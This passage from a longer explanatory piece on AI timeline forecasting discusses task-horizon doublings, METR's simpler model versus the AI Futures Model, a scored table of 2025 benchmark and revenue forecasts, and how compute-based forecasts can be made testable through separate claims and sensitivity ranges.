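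Forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon AI needs. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the AI Futures team guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to improve itself seriously. Starting from a horizon of one eight-hour working day, three working weeks is about four doublings away and three working months is about six. At four months per doubling, choosing the longer horizon delays the forecast date by only eight months.

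Whether doublings speed up or slow down matters much more. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and the milestone is ten doublings away. The milestone is 40 months away if every doubling takes the same time, 26 months if each takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10 percent more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model for this sensitivity. One of that model's 33 parameters controls whether doublings speed up, and changing it alone could move the forecast for Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

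METR's alternative model has eight parameters and predicts that 99 percent of AI research and development will be automated around 2032. A simpler model is easier to inspect, but it can leave out a factor that turns out to matter, as Bio Anchors left out uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months after the group published its model. By mid-2026 the group's dates were slightly earlier again, and its evidence also included revenue and measurements of how much AI speeds up work. The added evidence makes the forecast less dependent on one set of programming tasks, but it does not establish the sufficiency claim that a long horizon on those tasks is enough to run a company without engineers.

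### How forecasts for 2025 scored

Short-range forecasts can already be scored, unlike forecasts of distant milestones. At about the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people to predict that year's results, and Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
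| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

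The forecasters did well on two benchmarks, were too cautious on two and too optimistic on one. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Part of the revenue error came from a starting figure that was several months old, but even the figure for the end of 2024 would have had to grow 4.8-fold to reach the actual revenue.

Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030, so they were not a neutral sample. Those who expected this later were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner. People who agree about next year's benchmarks can therefore still disagree about the following decade, because they disagree about what high scores make possible. For example, RE-Bench tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many projects at once.

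*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. Kokotajlo and his co-authors calculated in early 2026 that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace they had described, though most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. Bio Anchors had underestimated progress in the same technology, which is another reason not to apply a standard correction to every compute-based forecast.

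### Making a compute forecast that others can score

Timelines based on compute should state the three claims separately, each with its own probability. A forecaster might be 80 percent confident that some developer will reach a stated amount of effective compute by 2032, and 60 percent confident that this amount would produce the capability within two years, which gives a 48 percent chance of the capability by 2034 through that route. If the compute arrives and the capability does not, readers can see which claim failed. Moravec and Markram gave only a date, which made it hard to separate a good hardware forecast from a doubtful idea about what the hardware would do.

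Forecasts based on compute should give growth rates as ranges and sample related rates jointly. Physical compute, algorithmic progress and AI's help with research affect one another, so a model that samples them independently will produce too few very early and very late dates.

Changing one input at a time then shows how far the date moves. The example below starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and a target 10¹² times higher, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year. Those values give 2032.

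| Input changed | Range tried | Resulting dates |
|---|---|---|
| Compute required | 100 times less to 100 times more | 2030–2034 |
| Growth in physical compute | 5-fold to 2-fold a year | 2030–2035 |
| Algorithmic progress | 50-fold to none | 2025–2042 |

Ho and colleagues could not rule out the last range. Its early end has already passed without transformative AI, so either progress was slower than that date assumes or the target is too low. A test like this in 2020 would have shifted attention from the choice of anchor to algorithmic progress.

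Finally, a forecast should name the behaviour that would count as success and who will judge it. "Human-level" and "brain-scale" leave too much to argue about afterwards. The Automated Coder milestone is better because it concerns what a company would choose to do, although outsiders would have to infer that choice, and companies may never face it. OpenWorm's standard is stricter because it requires that statistical tests be unable to distinguish the simulated worm's movement from recordings of real worms. Any laboratory with the recordings and the software could run that test, whatever the simulation's neuron count.
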